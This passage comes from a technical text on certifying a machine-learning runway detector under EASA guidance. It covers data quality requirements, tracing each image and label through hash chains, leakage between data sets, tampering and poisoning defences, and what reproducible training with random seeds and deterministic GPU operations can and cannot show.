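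Testing doesn't fully verify the weights, but that doesn't mean qualifying the framework would help. A framework with complete TQL-3 evidence would calculate its gradients exactly as specified, and the result would still be 5 million numbers that nobody can review, learned from images that may not include a wet runway under a low sun. Qualification would rule out one cause of bad weights, but gaps in the data seem a more likely cause, and evidence about PyTorch doesn't address them. Training images from more varied airports, a narrower operational design domain and the pilots' cross-check all improve safety more for the same money.

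The case for scrutinising the evaluation script, the loader and the test labels is much stronger, because the rule of three starts from a count of failures. If the script has dropped 540 pictures, the count of zero is wrong and 3/n is not a valid bound on the failure rate. The draft industry standard makes this scrutiny more important. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds. A developer who follows that approach therefore has a safety case that can be no more reliable than the software that measured the performance.

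Developers need credit from the training process itself if they claim that retraining would produce an equivalent network, or that small changes to the data wouldn't change it much. Testing the finished weights can't support these claims, which depend on the training environment having behaved as recorded.

### Proposals for new criteria

ED-12C's three tool qualification criteria fit data tools poorly. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) reviews how tools are classified under DO-330 and under DO-200B, which covers the processing of aeronautical data such as navigation databases, when these standards are applied to machine-learning work. It proposes extending the qualification criteria to cover tools for managing data and training models.

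DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data, is a sensible precedent to consult. Like a set of weights, a navigation database passes through a chain of ground software before it is loaded onto an aircraft, and an error introduced there can reach the cockpit even if the flight code has no faults. The comparison is limited because individual weights have no equivalent of the survey against which one can check a waypoint in the database.

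In the compiler debate, a developer qualifies a tool when nobody has checked its output. Dmitriev and colleagues also propose qualification as a mitigation for some of the known gaps in verifying machine learning, so that confidence in the tools makes up for what testing and review of the model can't provide. Qualifying the framework runs into the practical obstacle already described, but qualifying data tools looks much more feasible because they are smaller and often written in-house.

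Later work has addressed the question but not settled it. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) cites Dmitriev's work on the limitations of the tool standards. It concentrates on level D and structures its test cases with ideas from the ML Test Score, a published scheme for scoring how well a team has tested a machine-learning system. It also emphasises traceability and validation, principles adapted from critical space systems.

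Waller lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as one of the themes of EASA's 2024–2027 phase, alongside the rulemaking and Issue 03. This theme concerns tools that contain AI, such as a program that uses a language model to write tests, so it does not cover training frameworks. A labelling tool in which a neural network proposes the corners and a person accepts or moves them seems to be both a tool that contains AI and part of the training environment. Its errors are also harder to catch in review, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions.

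ED-324 is still in draft, so the detector's developers have no published industry standard for the questions LM-03 leaves open. They would have to propose their own interpretation to EASA and settle it for their project, most likely in a Certification Review Item, before training the network they intend to certify. If they settled it afterwards, an unfavourable answer about the loader or the labelling tool might mean preparing the data again and repeating the training.

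## Tracing training data back to its source

Suppose the runway detector has been in service for two years when pilots report that its display puts the aircraft about 16 metres too high at one airport. The runway there has a displaced threshold, with the painted line that marks the start of the landing area 300 metres past the start of the pavement. The detector marks the start of the pavement instead of this line. On a three-degree approach, 300 metres along the ground corresponds to about 16 metres of height.

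An engineer debugging conventional software would trace a wrong output to a line of code. When a neural network with 5 million weights puts the corners in the wrong place, the engineer has to find out which images taught it to do so, who labelled them, and which other models were trained on them. This is possible only if the team kept records before and during training. EASA anticipates this need in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which states that organisations should collect operational data, monitor in-service events and resolve the shortcomings they find.

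Data traceability is the ability to follow each item in a data set back through every processing step to its source. It lets a team identify the images a model learned from, but not prove which of them caused a particular error, because all 84,000 training images affected the weights. To test whether suspect labels caused the error, the team has to correct them, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away. That comparison means little unless the team can reproduce its training runs.

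### The data quality requirements

Under Objective DA-04 of Issue 02, the applicant captures data quality requirements (DQRs) for all the data used to train, test and verify the constituent. EASA lists eight subjects that the DQRs should cover at a minimum. The right-hand column gives requirements that the detector's team might write.

| Subject in DA-04 | Possible requirement for the runway detector |
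| --- | --- |
| Relevance to the intended use | Every image shows a daylight approach to a paved runway from between 0.5 and 3 nautical miles |
| Ability to determine the origin | Every image has an airport, runway, approach number, camera serial number and time |
| Annotation process | A second person checks every label against a written guideline |
| Format, accuracy and resolution | Images measure 2,448 by 2,048 pixels, and labelled corners are within 2 pixels of the true position |
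| Traceability from the origin through the whole pipeline | Stored records lead from any training image to its camera file |
| Protection against corruption in storage, processing or transmission | Software checks every file for changes before each use |
| Completeness and representativeness | At least 200 images exist for each combination of visibility, sun height and distance |
| Independence between the data sets | No airport contributes images to more than one set |

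Origin and traceability are separate requirements, and a team can meet one without the other. A folder name such as "Airport 23, March 2024" gives the origin of the images in it but doesn't show what a cleaning script later did to them.

EASA's suggested means of compliance starts from Section 2.3.2 of ED-76A, the European edition of the aeronautical data standard DO-200B, which describes data by accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. EASA keeps most of these, replaces assurance level with integrity (assurance that nothing has corrupted the data), and adds annotation quality and any necessary manipulation of the data, such as anonymisation. Timeliness matters for photographs because airports repaint markings and move thresholds, so an old image can show a runway layout that no longer exists.

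A supplier who finds a wrong waypoint in a navigation database can correct it and issue a new database. The detector's team can trace a bad label and fix it, but the model on the aircraft stays the same unless they train a new one to replace it.

EASA expects data quality requirements (DQRs) to become stricter as the assurance level rises, and under DA-07 the applicant has to confirm that they are the right requirements. Objective DM-07 covers verifying that the data meets them, and EASA suggests a means of compliance for each main quality. DM-07-4 calls for "unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data, including intermediate data", and for evidence that each operation on the data is reproducible. EASA adds that this matters most where a team cleans or transforms data.

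### From the camera to the data sets

Under DM-01, the applicant identifies its data sources and collects data that fits the operational design domain (ODD) and the DQRs. For the detector, the useful record is the camera's serial number and settings, the aircraft's position, the time, and an approach number shared by all frames from one landing. The link between an image and its record often breaks on the first day, when import software renames the files or saves them in another format without the position data. Sampling can break it too. If an engineer keeps every fifth frame and discards blurred ones, the record has to list what was left out. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether winter images are missing because no one flew in winter or because a filter rejected them. If the team fills gaps with altered copies of images or simulated ones, each must be marked as such and linked to whatever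 produced it.

Labelling comes next, under DM-02-SL, where the applicant makes sure that the annotated data satisfies the DQRs. Under Issue 02, the applicant creates, refines and reviews a set of annotation requirements that all data points follow. These requirements will change during the project, so each label needs a record of the version that applied, the annotator, the tool version and the date. Traceability is usually lost when labels are overwritten. If a reviewer moves a corner and the tool saves the new position over the old one, the evidence that the first annotator misunderstood the task is lost.

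If a neural network proposes the corners, the record also needs to include the proposal, the person's decision and the time spent on it. EASA's 2026 conference paper allows an AI-based tool to remain unqualified only with full and independent verification. The time matters because a person who accepts four hundred proposals in ten minutes has hardly verified them.

Cleaning falls under DM-03 and DM-04. The operations that EASA lists include harmonising units, filling in missing values, correcting erroneous ones and dealing with outliers, and a mechanism should keep the data in compliance with the DQRs after each transformation. The hardest errors to find are what EASA calls inliers, which are wrong values inside the permitted range. For example, a script might read the height of an image taken at 250 metres (about 820 feet) as 250 feet. On a three-degree approach, the software would then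 place the image 0.8 nautical miles from the runway instead of 2.6. Both distances are inside the ODD, so a range check would not catch the error. An engineer who notices one such image can find all the others if the script version and original values are on record, but not if someone corrected the numbers by hand in a spreadsheet.

Under DM-05, feature engineering means turning cleaned data into inputs that better suit the learning algorithm, such as calculating speed from positions and times. Many camera-based systems skip this step because the network learns its own features from the pixels. Where a team does use it, discarding the cleaned data breaks the trace back to the source. For example, many different pairs of positions give the same speed, so nobody can recover the positions from the speed.

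Normalisation rescales the numbers so that training behaves well. One common form is

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the values in the data set and σ their standard deviation. With μ = 110 and σ = 50, a pixel of brightness 128 becomes 0.36. If the team adds images and the constants move to 112 and 51, the same pixel becomes 0.31. Every normalised image therefore depends on every image that went into the constants, and the record has to include μ, σ and the list of images behind them. The aircraft software needs the same two constants, which the team would capture under DA-05, the objective on pre-processing in operation.

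The last step is allocation, in which DM-06 requires the applicant to divide the data into training, validation and test sets that meet the independence requirements. The record consists of a manifest, which lists every image and its set, and the rule that produced the list. If a training script reshuffles and splits the images each time it starts, nobody can tell after the second run which images the first model was trained on.

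### One image, from camera file to training crop

A content hash, which is calculated from a file's contents, identifies the file more reliably than its name does, because two different files can share a name and one file can have several. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one pixel in an image produces a very different hash, and no practical method is publicly known for making a second file with the same hash.

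To build a chain, the software records the input hashes, the script's version and settings, and the output hash at every step. Here is the chain for one image, with each hash cut to four characters.

| Step | Record | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import | Approach 0417, frame 212, camera 07, 12 March 2024; import tool 1.4 | Memory card | 9f3a |
| Decoding | Decoding script, revision 8e2d | 9f3a | c41b |
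| Labelling | Annotator 14, guideline 2, labelling tool 3.2 | c41b | 5d07 |
| Review | Reviewer 3, guideline 2; moved one corner by 6 pixels | c41b, 5d07 | e8c2 |
| Cleaning | Cleaning script, revision 31fa; converted height from metres to feet | 9f3a | a6b9 |
| Allocation | Data release 7, split by airport; training set | c41b, e8c2, a6b9 | Manifest 70d4 |
| Cropping | Cropping script, revision b55c; offset (1000, 700), scale 0.5 | c41b, e8c2 | 1e96 |

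The crop is the piece of the image that the network sees. Its label puts one runway corner at (155, 132), measured in pixels from the top left. The recorded scale and offset can be used to convert this position back to full-image coordinates, since 155 / 0.5 + 1000 = 1310 and 132 / 0.5 + 700 = 964. Label e8c2 should have that corner at (1310, 964) in the full image. If it has (1310, 960), the cropping script has a bug, and every crop that revision b55c made is suspect.

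To show that an operation is reproducible, as DM-07-4 calls for, the team reruns the recorded script on the recorded input and compares hashes. However, a newer image library may decode a few pixels one brightness step differently, which is harmless but changes the hash completely. The team can either preserve the old library along with the script or set a tolerance (say, no pixel off by more than 1 in 255) and compare the images themselves. EASA doesn't specify in Issue 02 whether reproducible means identical or close enough.

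It is also unclear what the word means for a person. Annotator 14 would probably click a pixel or two away from the first position if asked to mark the same corner next week. A sensible reading is that the team treats the clicks as source data, preserves them rather than repeating them, and measures how far two annotators typically differ. EASA would still need to accept that reading.

Many training programs cut a new random crop of each image on every pass. A hundred passes over 84,000 images make 8.4 million crops, which at 512 by 512 pixels in colour would fill about 6.6 terabytes. Developers do not need to store the crops if the script calculates each offset from the image's hash and the pass number, because it can then recreate any crop on demand.

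Objective CM-01 puts all this under configuration management, which means identifying files, storing them and controlling changes to them. EASA's principles include versioning, baselining (fixing a set of versions that belong together), change control, reproducibility, problem reporting and archiving. The suggested means of compliance treats the collected data, the three data sets used for the frozen model, and all the tooling that transformed the data as configuration items. The manifests for discarded candidate models aren't on that list, but they are worth keeping because they take up almost no space and the next step is much harder without them.

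### From one bad label to every model

Crop 1e96 shows a runway with a displaced threshold at one of the training airports. The engineer investigating the pilots' reports opens the crop and sees the corners marked at the start of the pavement. The engineer then searches back for the cause, and afterwards forward for everything the cause affected.

1. The crop's record leads to label e8c2, and from there to the original label 5d07 and guideline 2.
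2. Guideline 2 tells annotators to mark the four corners of the runway and does not mention displaced thresholds. Reviewer 3 worked from the same document, so the review could not have caught the mistake.
3. The engineer searches for every label made under guideline 2 at an airport with a displaced threshold and finds three airports with 6,000 images. Two of the airports are in the training set and one is in the test set.
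4. Releases 5, 6 and 7 of the data contain those images.
5. The team trained 14 models on the three releases, 13 of which it discarded. The other one is in service.

The third step also explains why testing missed the fault. The 2,000 images from the test airport, 11% of the test set, had the same wrong labels. With the labels corrected, the result for one of the nine test airports changes from pass to fail.

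The list of 14 models may be too short. If the team used one of them to propose labels for new images, those labels may repeat the misunderstanding in data that no annotator saw under guideline 2. A model that never trained on a bad image can also be affected, because engineers chose between candidates by their scores on validation data, which may also include bad images. The records therefore have to cover what each model was used for as well as what went into it.

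### Leakage between the sets

Leakage occurs when the training data contains information about the test images, which inflates the test score. Comparing file hashes detects the simplest kind in seconds, because a file that appears in both sets has the same hash in both.

Two frames from one landing are harder to match, because they look almost the same but have unrelated hashes. If the team had split consecutive frames at random, with 70% going to training, a test frame would have had at least one of its two neighbours in the training set 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). A short query finds these leaks by using the approach number to count the sets in which each approach appears. Any count above one is a leak.

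EASA's wording on independence is a little inconsistent. Issue 02 defines independent sets as sharing no common data and having "a certain level of statistical independence", but DM-07-5, on the test set for safety-related applications, explains independence only as having no common data point. Two neighbouring frames placed in different sets would meet that explanation but fail the definition. A note to DA-04 also allows for an acceptable ratio of common data between the sets in low-criticality applications, while DM-07-5 has no such allowance for anything safety-related. The detector's team avoids both problems by splitting the data by airport and writing that rule into its DQRs.

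Splitting the data by airport doesn't remove every influence that the training and test images share. If a single camera with a smear on its lens took all 120,000 pictures, the network can learn to work around the smear, which will improve its score on test images with the same smear. The errors EASA says an applicant should look for include those caused by collecting data from a single source and by using different cameras in development and in operation. Including the camera's serial number in each record makes it possible to check for these errors.

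Normalisation can also leak information from the test set into training. EASA describes allocation as the last step of data management, so a team that follows the order of the text literally would calculate μ and σ from all 120,000 images, including the 18,000 test images. Two constants calculated from that many images reveal very little about the test set, so the effect on the detector's score would be negligible. The leak can matter with small data sets, and calculating the constants from the training images alone avoids it with no extra work. An auditor can check the normalisation step's input list to see which images the team used.

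*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a two-year research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out for EASA. It lists inappropriate data splits among the common mistakes in building machine-learning systems. Splitting mistakes are easy to make because they raise the score without causing anything to fail.

### Outside data, outside labellers and tampering

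A team that buys 20,000 runway images from a survey company, or downloads them, usually can't see what happened to them before they arrived. EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage in the pipeline as the origin, provided that the applicant clarifies how the data was managed between the true origin and that stage. For the purchased images, delivery would become the origin, and the team would hash every file on receipt.

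The concession is practical, but it means the trace ends at the delivery. If those images turn out to have wrong positions, the engineer can find every model that used them but not the cause of the error. Leakage is also harder to detect, because purchased files may lack approach numbers and may include re-compressed copies of pictures the team already has. One remedy is a perceptual hash, which is calculated from the coarse pattern of light and dark and stays nearly the same when someone re-saves or shrinks a picture. A better one is a contract that requires the supplier to keep the camera files and provide the time, position and camera for each image.

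For outsourced labelling, EASA lets the applicant decide which DQRs the supplier has to achieve, and this choice affects what the applicant can trace later. Labelling firms often have three people mark each image and return the average. The three original sets of marks are intermediate data, and they are worth requesting because a 40-pixel disagreement probably means that people read the guideline differently, which the average hides. The supplier needn't name its workers, since a stable number for each is enough to find everything that person marked. The applicant can also check the supplier's accuracy by mixing in images whose corners it has calculated from surveyed coordinates.

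The DQRs also cover protection against corruption. Hashes work well against accidental corruption, such as from a failing disk or an interrupted copy. They are weaker against deliberate tampering, because a person with access to both the images and the manifest can alter an image, recalculate its hash and update the manifest. The team therefore has to sign the manifest digitally and store it separately, under the control of people who can't edit the images.

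Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data. An attacker might add a small coloured panel beside the runway in 200 training images (0.24% of them) and shift their labels by 20 pixels. The detector would behave normally until someone put up such a panel, and the test would not reveal the problem because no test image contains one. If the attacker uses a legitimate labelling account, the hashes and signatures will all be valid. Provenance records can help an investigator afterwards by showing that the 200 labels came from one account on one night.

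ORG-02, one of EASA's provisions for organisations, covers continuous assessment of information security risks and includes unauthorised changes to the three data sets among its threat scenarios. It has a firmer legal basis than the DQRs. Two EU regulations on information security in aviation, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, became applicable in 2025 and 2026, and EASA expects organisations that work with machine learning to manage data poisoning in order to comply with them.

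### What has proved practicable

The MLEAP project tested how well the data requirements work in practice, concentrating on completeness and representativeness. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), draws on more than 80 references and identifies more than fifteen factors that influence those two qualities. The researchers tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft surfaces, and avoiding drone collisions. The methods gave usable results on numerical tables and images, but nothing helpful on numerical representations of speech. None of the tested methods isolated even a subset of the factors, and all the methods require rigorous expert analysis.

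Traceability ought to be easier to check than completeness, which is a matter of judgement. A program can check whether the records lead from each of the 84,000 crops to a camera file. Judging completeness also depends on traceability, because an expert deciding whether the detector has enough images with a low winter sun needs to know when and where each one was taken. Galibert and colleagues describe using feedback from the trained model to adjust the data set, so a project will go through many releases of its data and has to keep them distinct.

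Published figures on the cost of such records are hard to find, but the records need little computing or storage. If each camera file is 7.5 megabytes, the detector's 120,000 images total 0.9 terabytes, which one computer reading 500 megabytes a second can hash in half an hour. Eight one-kilobyte records per image add about a gigabyte. Nearly all the expense is people's time, mainly spent getting every script, supplier and engineer to write the records.

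Designers of specialised tools tend to assume that someone has already traced the data to its source. Christensen and colleagues propose a reproducible method for deriving an ODD from data. Identical documented inputs give the same result, and in exact arithmetic this holds even if the records arrive in a different order. They map the method to DM-07 on that basis, but write that tracing the inputs to source and intermediate data remains the responsibility of the surrounding data-management process.

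Shared formats for these records are appearing outside aviation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) covers the AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI system, modelled on the parts lists that companies keep for software. It compares the information such a list needs with what SPDX 3.0, an open format for these lists, can record. The format has fields for who originated a data set, how they collected it, where to download it and how they pre-processed it. These fields would suit a purchased data set well, but they describe the set as a whole, so they wouldn't trace crop 1e96 to reviewer 3. Version 3.0 had no field for the configuration of the training environment, but one was proposed for version 3.1.

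Health care is moving in the same direction, and *AI Model Passport* (2025) proposes a framework for tracing both data and systems in that field. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026) reviews the research for embedded systems, which include the detector. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) examines how practitioners show regulators that their training data meets quality requirements under the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. It compares the technical and legal meanings of terms such as traceability, which engineers take to mean tracking changes to the data. The AI Act's provisions under that heading cover automatic logging and record-keeping, so a team could log everything its detector does in flight and still be unable to find out who labelled a runway.

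A team that starts keeping records only after its first promising model would have to use folder dates, old emails and memory to work out how it made its early images. Some of those images will have no surviving camera file. The team can declare a later point as their origin and explain the gap to EASA, or retrain the model without them.

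## Random seeds and reproducible training

The engineer who traced the runway detector's 16-metre error to a labelling guideline still has to confirm the cause by correcting the labels, retraining and checking whether the error goes away. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same images usually produce different networks. The result therefore means little unless the team knows how much retraining on the old labels would have changed the detector.

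### What a seed fixes

Training programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that computes each number from the previous one and gives results that look random. The random seed is the number it starts from. A toy generator might multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 every time, while starting from 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. Real generators work the same way, but their sequences are far too long to repeat in practice.

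The detector's training program uses random numbers to set a starting value for each of the 5 million weights and to shuffle the 84,000 images before each pass. It also augments the images, altering them at random (a different crop, a little more brightness) to make the training data more varied. It may also use dropout, which sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

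Setting one seed is rarely enough to make training reproducible, because Python, the numerical package NumPy and the training framework each have their own random number generator, and so may every process that loads images. Results can also change when several uses share a generator. If a developer adds a random brightness change that draws one extra number per image, the later draws from that generator shift by one number per image, so the dropout pattern and the next shuffle change even though the seed is the same. Giving each use its own generator avoids this.

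### What a seed leaves open

Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The difference is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, but training usually runs in single precision or lower, where rounding is coarser. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models, gives an example in which (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ is 0 in single precision, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct 10⁻⁶.

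A GPU splits a long sum, such as the gradient for one weight, among many processing units. The fast way to combine the partial sums is to add each one as soon as its unit finishes, so the order of addition, and therefore the rounding error, depends on timing that no seed controls. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so a difference in one step carries into the next. If a difference of one part in 100 million doubled every 500 steps (an invented rate), it would be as large as the weights after about 13,300 steps, which is 5% of the way through the detector's training. Real training is about this sensitive. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites Summers and Dinneen as showing that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to vastly different final models.

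Timing is one of several things that a seed leaves open.

| Source of variation | Example | How the team removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of parallel additions | A GPU adds partial gradients as its units finish | Use deterministic versions of the operations |
| Automatic choice of routine | A library times several routines and keeps the fastest | Turn the search off |
| Library and driver versions | A new release rearranges a calculation | Keep the exact versions |
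| Processor type | Another GPU model splits the same sum into different pieces | Use the same model |
| Number of processors or threads | Two GPUs combine sums that one GPU would do alone | Use the same number |

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different processors. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that PyTorch, given the same seed, produced identical random integers on five GPU models for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, one older model produced different integers from the other four. Many layers in a network of 5 million weights have more than 40,960 weights. The detector's team can avoid the problem by saving the initial weights in a file of about 20 megabytes and loading them at the start of every run.

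### What EASA asks for

The relevant objectives are in Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, the non-binding guidance of March 2024. LM-07-SL calls for evidence that the training process is reproducible, and also covers the choice of model family and the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error a model family makes because it is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the trained model changes when the training data changes.

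Under EASA's suggested means of compliance, the applicant chooses a model family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance is high, "in order to ensure reproducibility". To estimate variance, EASA suggests methods such as k-fold sampling (training k times and leaving out a different part of the data each time) and bootstrapping (training on random resamples of the data). Each of these runs would end with different weights, so EASA seems to mean that the process should reliably produce networks of similar quality, not that it should produce the same network twice.

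EASA's objectives on data and learning do not mention random seeds. The closest is LM-02, under which the applicant captures requirements that include the strategy for initialising the weights. Fixing a seed is one way to support a claim of reproducibility, but it is not a requirement.

Under LM-08, the applicant shows that the selected model's estimated bias and variance meet the limits set earlier. EASA measures them as the mean and the statistical variance of the error on the training data, but doesn't say whether the variance is across images in one run or across several runs. Variance across images shows whether some images are much harder than others, but not how much the error would change if the model were retrained. An applicant can cover both readings by reporting both variances.

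LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithms. EASA lists disturbances to the training data as possible causes of instability, including replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors, and says that applicants may also consider random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. Managing these effects, it adds, supports the demonstration of "learning process repeatability". The apparent merging of reproducibility with learning stability in Proposed Issue 03 also fits a statistical understanding of reproducibility. (LM-12 also concerns stability, but of the finished network when its input picture changes slightly. A network can be very stable in that sense even if retraining would give a much worse one.)

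"Reproducible" can therefore mean at least three things, and a team should say in its plans which one it is claiming.

| Claim | Test for the runway detector | What a pass tells the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact repetition | The second run's 5 million weights have the same hash as the first run's | The records contain everything that determined the network |
| Repetition within a tolerance | The average corner error on the validation images differs by at most 0.1 pixels | The process survives a change such as a new GPU |
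| Same conclusion across seeds | All of 20 runs with different seeds meet the 3-pixel requirement | The result probably didn't depend on luck |

A tolerance has to apply to the network's behavior rather than its individual weights, since two equally good networks can have completely different weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes reproducibility from bitwise identity. It describes reproducibility as a traceable experiment, a measured variance and conclusions that don't depend on one hidden seed, which is close to what EASA's wording suggests.

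### How to repeat a run exactly

For *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classifiers and forecasting models 18,600 times to see how much results vary with the seed. They first removed every other source of randomness so that only the seed varied. Their method is worth following, and it has six steps when adapted to the detector.

1. Seed every generator identically at the start of the run, including those in the processes that load images.
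2. Switch the framework to deterministic operations. PyTorch then stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.
3. Turn off the automatic search for the fastest routine, and fix the working memory that Nvidia's matrix library uses, which otherwise can affect results.
4. Run everything in a container, a package that holds the exact version of each piece of software. Coakley and Gundersen used a published Nvidia container with PyTorch 2.2.0 and Python 3.10.
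5. Record the GPU model, the driver, the number of GPUs and threads, and the manifest of the training images.
6. Train twice and compare the results.

PyTorch can also warn about a nondeterministic operation and continue, as it does in the textbook's sample code. That is convenient for research, but a team producing certification evidence should set it to raise an error instead. With only a warning, a run can finish normally despite an uncontrolled operation, and the warning may go unread.

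For the last step, Coakley and Gundersen trained for a single pass on each machine with the same seed and checked that the accuracy matched. Comparing hashes of the weights is a stricter check, because two different networks can easily get the same number of images right. If the detector's team saves a hash after each of the 100 passes, it can also find the first pass where the runs differed if the comparison fails.

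Leaving out one reproducibility step can make the others ineffective. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) compares text classifiers for medical literature. Its pipeline set seeds for NumPy and TensorFlow but apparently did not turn on TensorFlow's determinism switch, and identical commands gave different results. The suspected cause was a library that optimises calculations as they run, but two runs with those optimisations disabled still differed. The investigation stopped there, and the paper instead reports the spread between runs, which is also a reasonable fallback for a certification applicant.

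How much determinism slows training depends on the network and the hardware. *EasyScale* (2022), which describes a system for training on a changing number of GPUs, measured eight models. For four of them, including BERT (a language model) and a Swin Transformer (an image model), determinism added less than 1% overhead, even across different types of GPU. The other four included ResNet50 and YOLOv3, an object detector that is probably the most similar of the eight to the runway detector. These four ran at about normal speed on GPUs of one type, but getting identical results across different types added an average overhead of 236%. If that figure is added time, a 20-hour training run would take about 67 hours.

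Making attention, the central operation in transformer models, deterministic can slow training even on one type of GPU. Qiang and colleagues report that a widely used implementation loses up to 37.9% of its throughput in the backward pass, which computes gradients, when it must add numbers in a fixed order. Their scheduling method makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. On CPUs, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites Intel's warning that using a fixed code path in its mathematics library can more than halve the speed. A detector built from convolutions and trained on one GPU should avoid most of these slowdowns.

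Exact repetition also works at much larger scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, as bitwise deterministic from end to end. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, partly by recording and replaying random values. The same paper cites the US Software Engineering Institute's argument that people often overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning, and that careful control of seeds and parallelism reduces it to well-understood engineering problems.

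PyTorch limits its reproducibility guarantee to one release on one platform. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) found bit-identical output across repeated launches in all 44 cases it tested on a single GPU, but cautions that the result applies only to the combination of GPU model, driver, CUDA version and framework build used. An applicant should word its own claim just as narrowly.

### How much the results vary

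Coakley and Gundersen trained each combination of model and data set 100 times, changing only the seed. The table gives five of their image-classification results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of tiny images with 10,000 test images each, and the flower test set has 1,020.

| Model and data | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Best run minus worst (points) | Most that independent errors could give (points) |
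| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.19% | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 0.61 | 3.19 | 0.27 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 1.41 | 6.58 | 0.47 |
| ResNet101, flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 | 9.02 | 1.23 |
| Pre-trained ViT-B-16, flowers | 99.56% | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The last column is a calculation from their figures. If every network were equally good overall, and each run simply got a different handful of borderline images wrong, the standard deviation of the accuracy could be at most

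√( a(1 − a) / n )

where a is the mean accuracy and n the number of test images. The first and last rows are within that limit, so their variation could be luck on particular images. In the other three rows the spread is too large for that explanation, and some of those runs must have produced worse networks.

This distinction matters for safety, and the evidence on it is mixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that scores from standard training on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, vary significantly on the test set but very little on the wider population of images that the test set samples. That is reassuring if the detector behaves like the first row. The ResNet56 result on CIFAR-10 suggests that this pattern doesn't always hold, and the team can't tell which row their network resembles without training it several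 times.

Longer training reduced the variation between runs, up to a point. The best and worst of 100 ResNet20 runs were 11.04 points apart after 10 passes over the data and 1.18 points apart after 200. A team that estimates the variation from short trial runs would probably overestimate it. Among the image classifiers, neither model size nor average accuracy reliably predicted the spread.

All these runs had different seeds, but two runs with the same seed can also differ because of the hardware and software. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones, and concluded that nearly 74% of the variation came from the GPUs. The share is 55% in terms of variance, which is the usual way to divide up variation. *LODESTAR* (2026), on a system for answering questions from documents,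 reports a much smaller same-seed effect. Repeating a run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across three seeds for the training data. However, this result comes from a single repeat of a 300-step run, which leaves small differences little time to grow.

Shares like these are hard to interpret because the effects of different sources of randomness don't add up. Summers and Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that every source has a similar effect on how much the trained models differ. Changing a single bit sends training down a different path, and it hardly matters what caused the change. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, studied the role of hardware and software tools. Coakley and Gundersen summarise their conclusion as an instruction to control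 nondeterminism at every level of the stack or not bother. For the detector's team, that means a fixed seed without deterministic operations achieves very little.

The best-known figures are older and come from *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2021), which calls the effect of parallelism, optimisation and rounding in the libraries "implementation-level variance". Coakley and Gundersen report that it found accuracy differences of up to 10.8 points between runs with different random choices. Implementation effects alone produced differences of up to 2.9 points overall and 52.4 points for a single class of image. Libraries have changed a good deal since then, so these figures may not apply to a project starting now.

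The contrast between 2.9 and 52.4 is still a useful warning. If 360 of the detector's 18,000 validation images have a low sun, a network that gets half of those wrong loses only one percentage point overall. Two runs could score nearly the same even if one fails badly in winter, so the team should compare them for each airport and condition as well as on average.

### Why one seed can't satisfy LM-11

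A stability analysis measures how much the trained network changes when something in the training changes, such as the random seed. A team that always trains with seed 42 cannot measure how much its results vary between seeds. If 3 seeds in 20 would produce a detector that misses the 3-pixel requirement, the team would not discover this by repeating the seed 42 run exactly.

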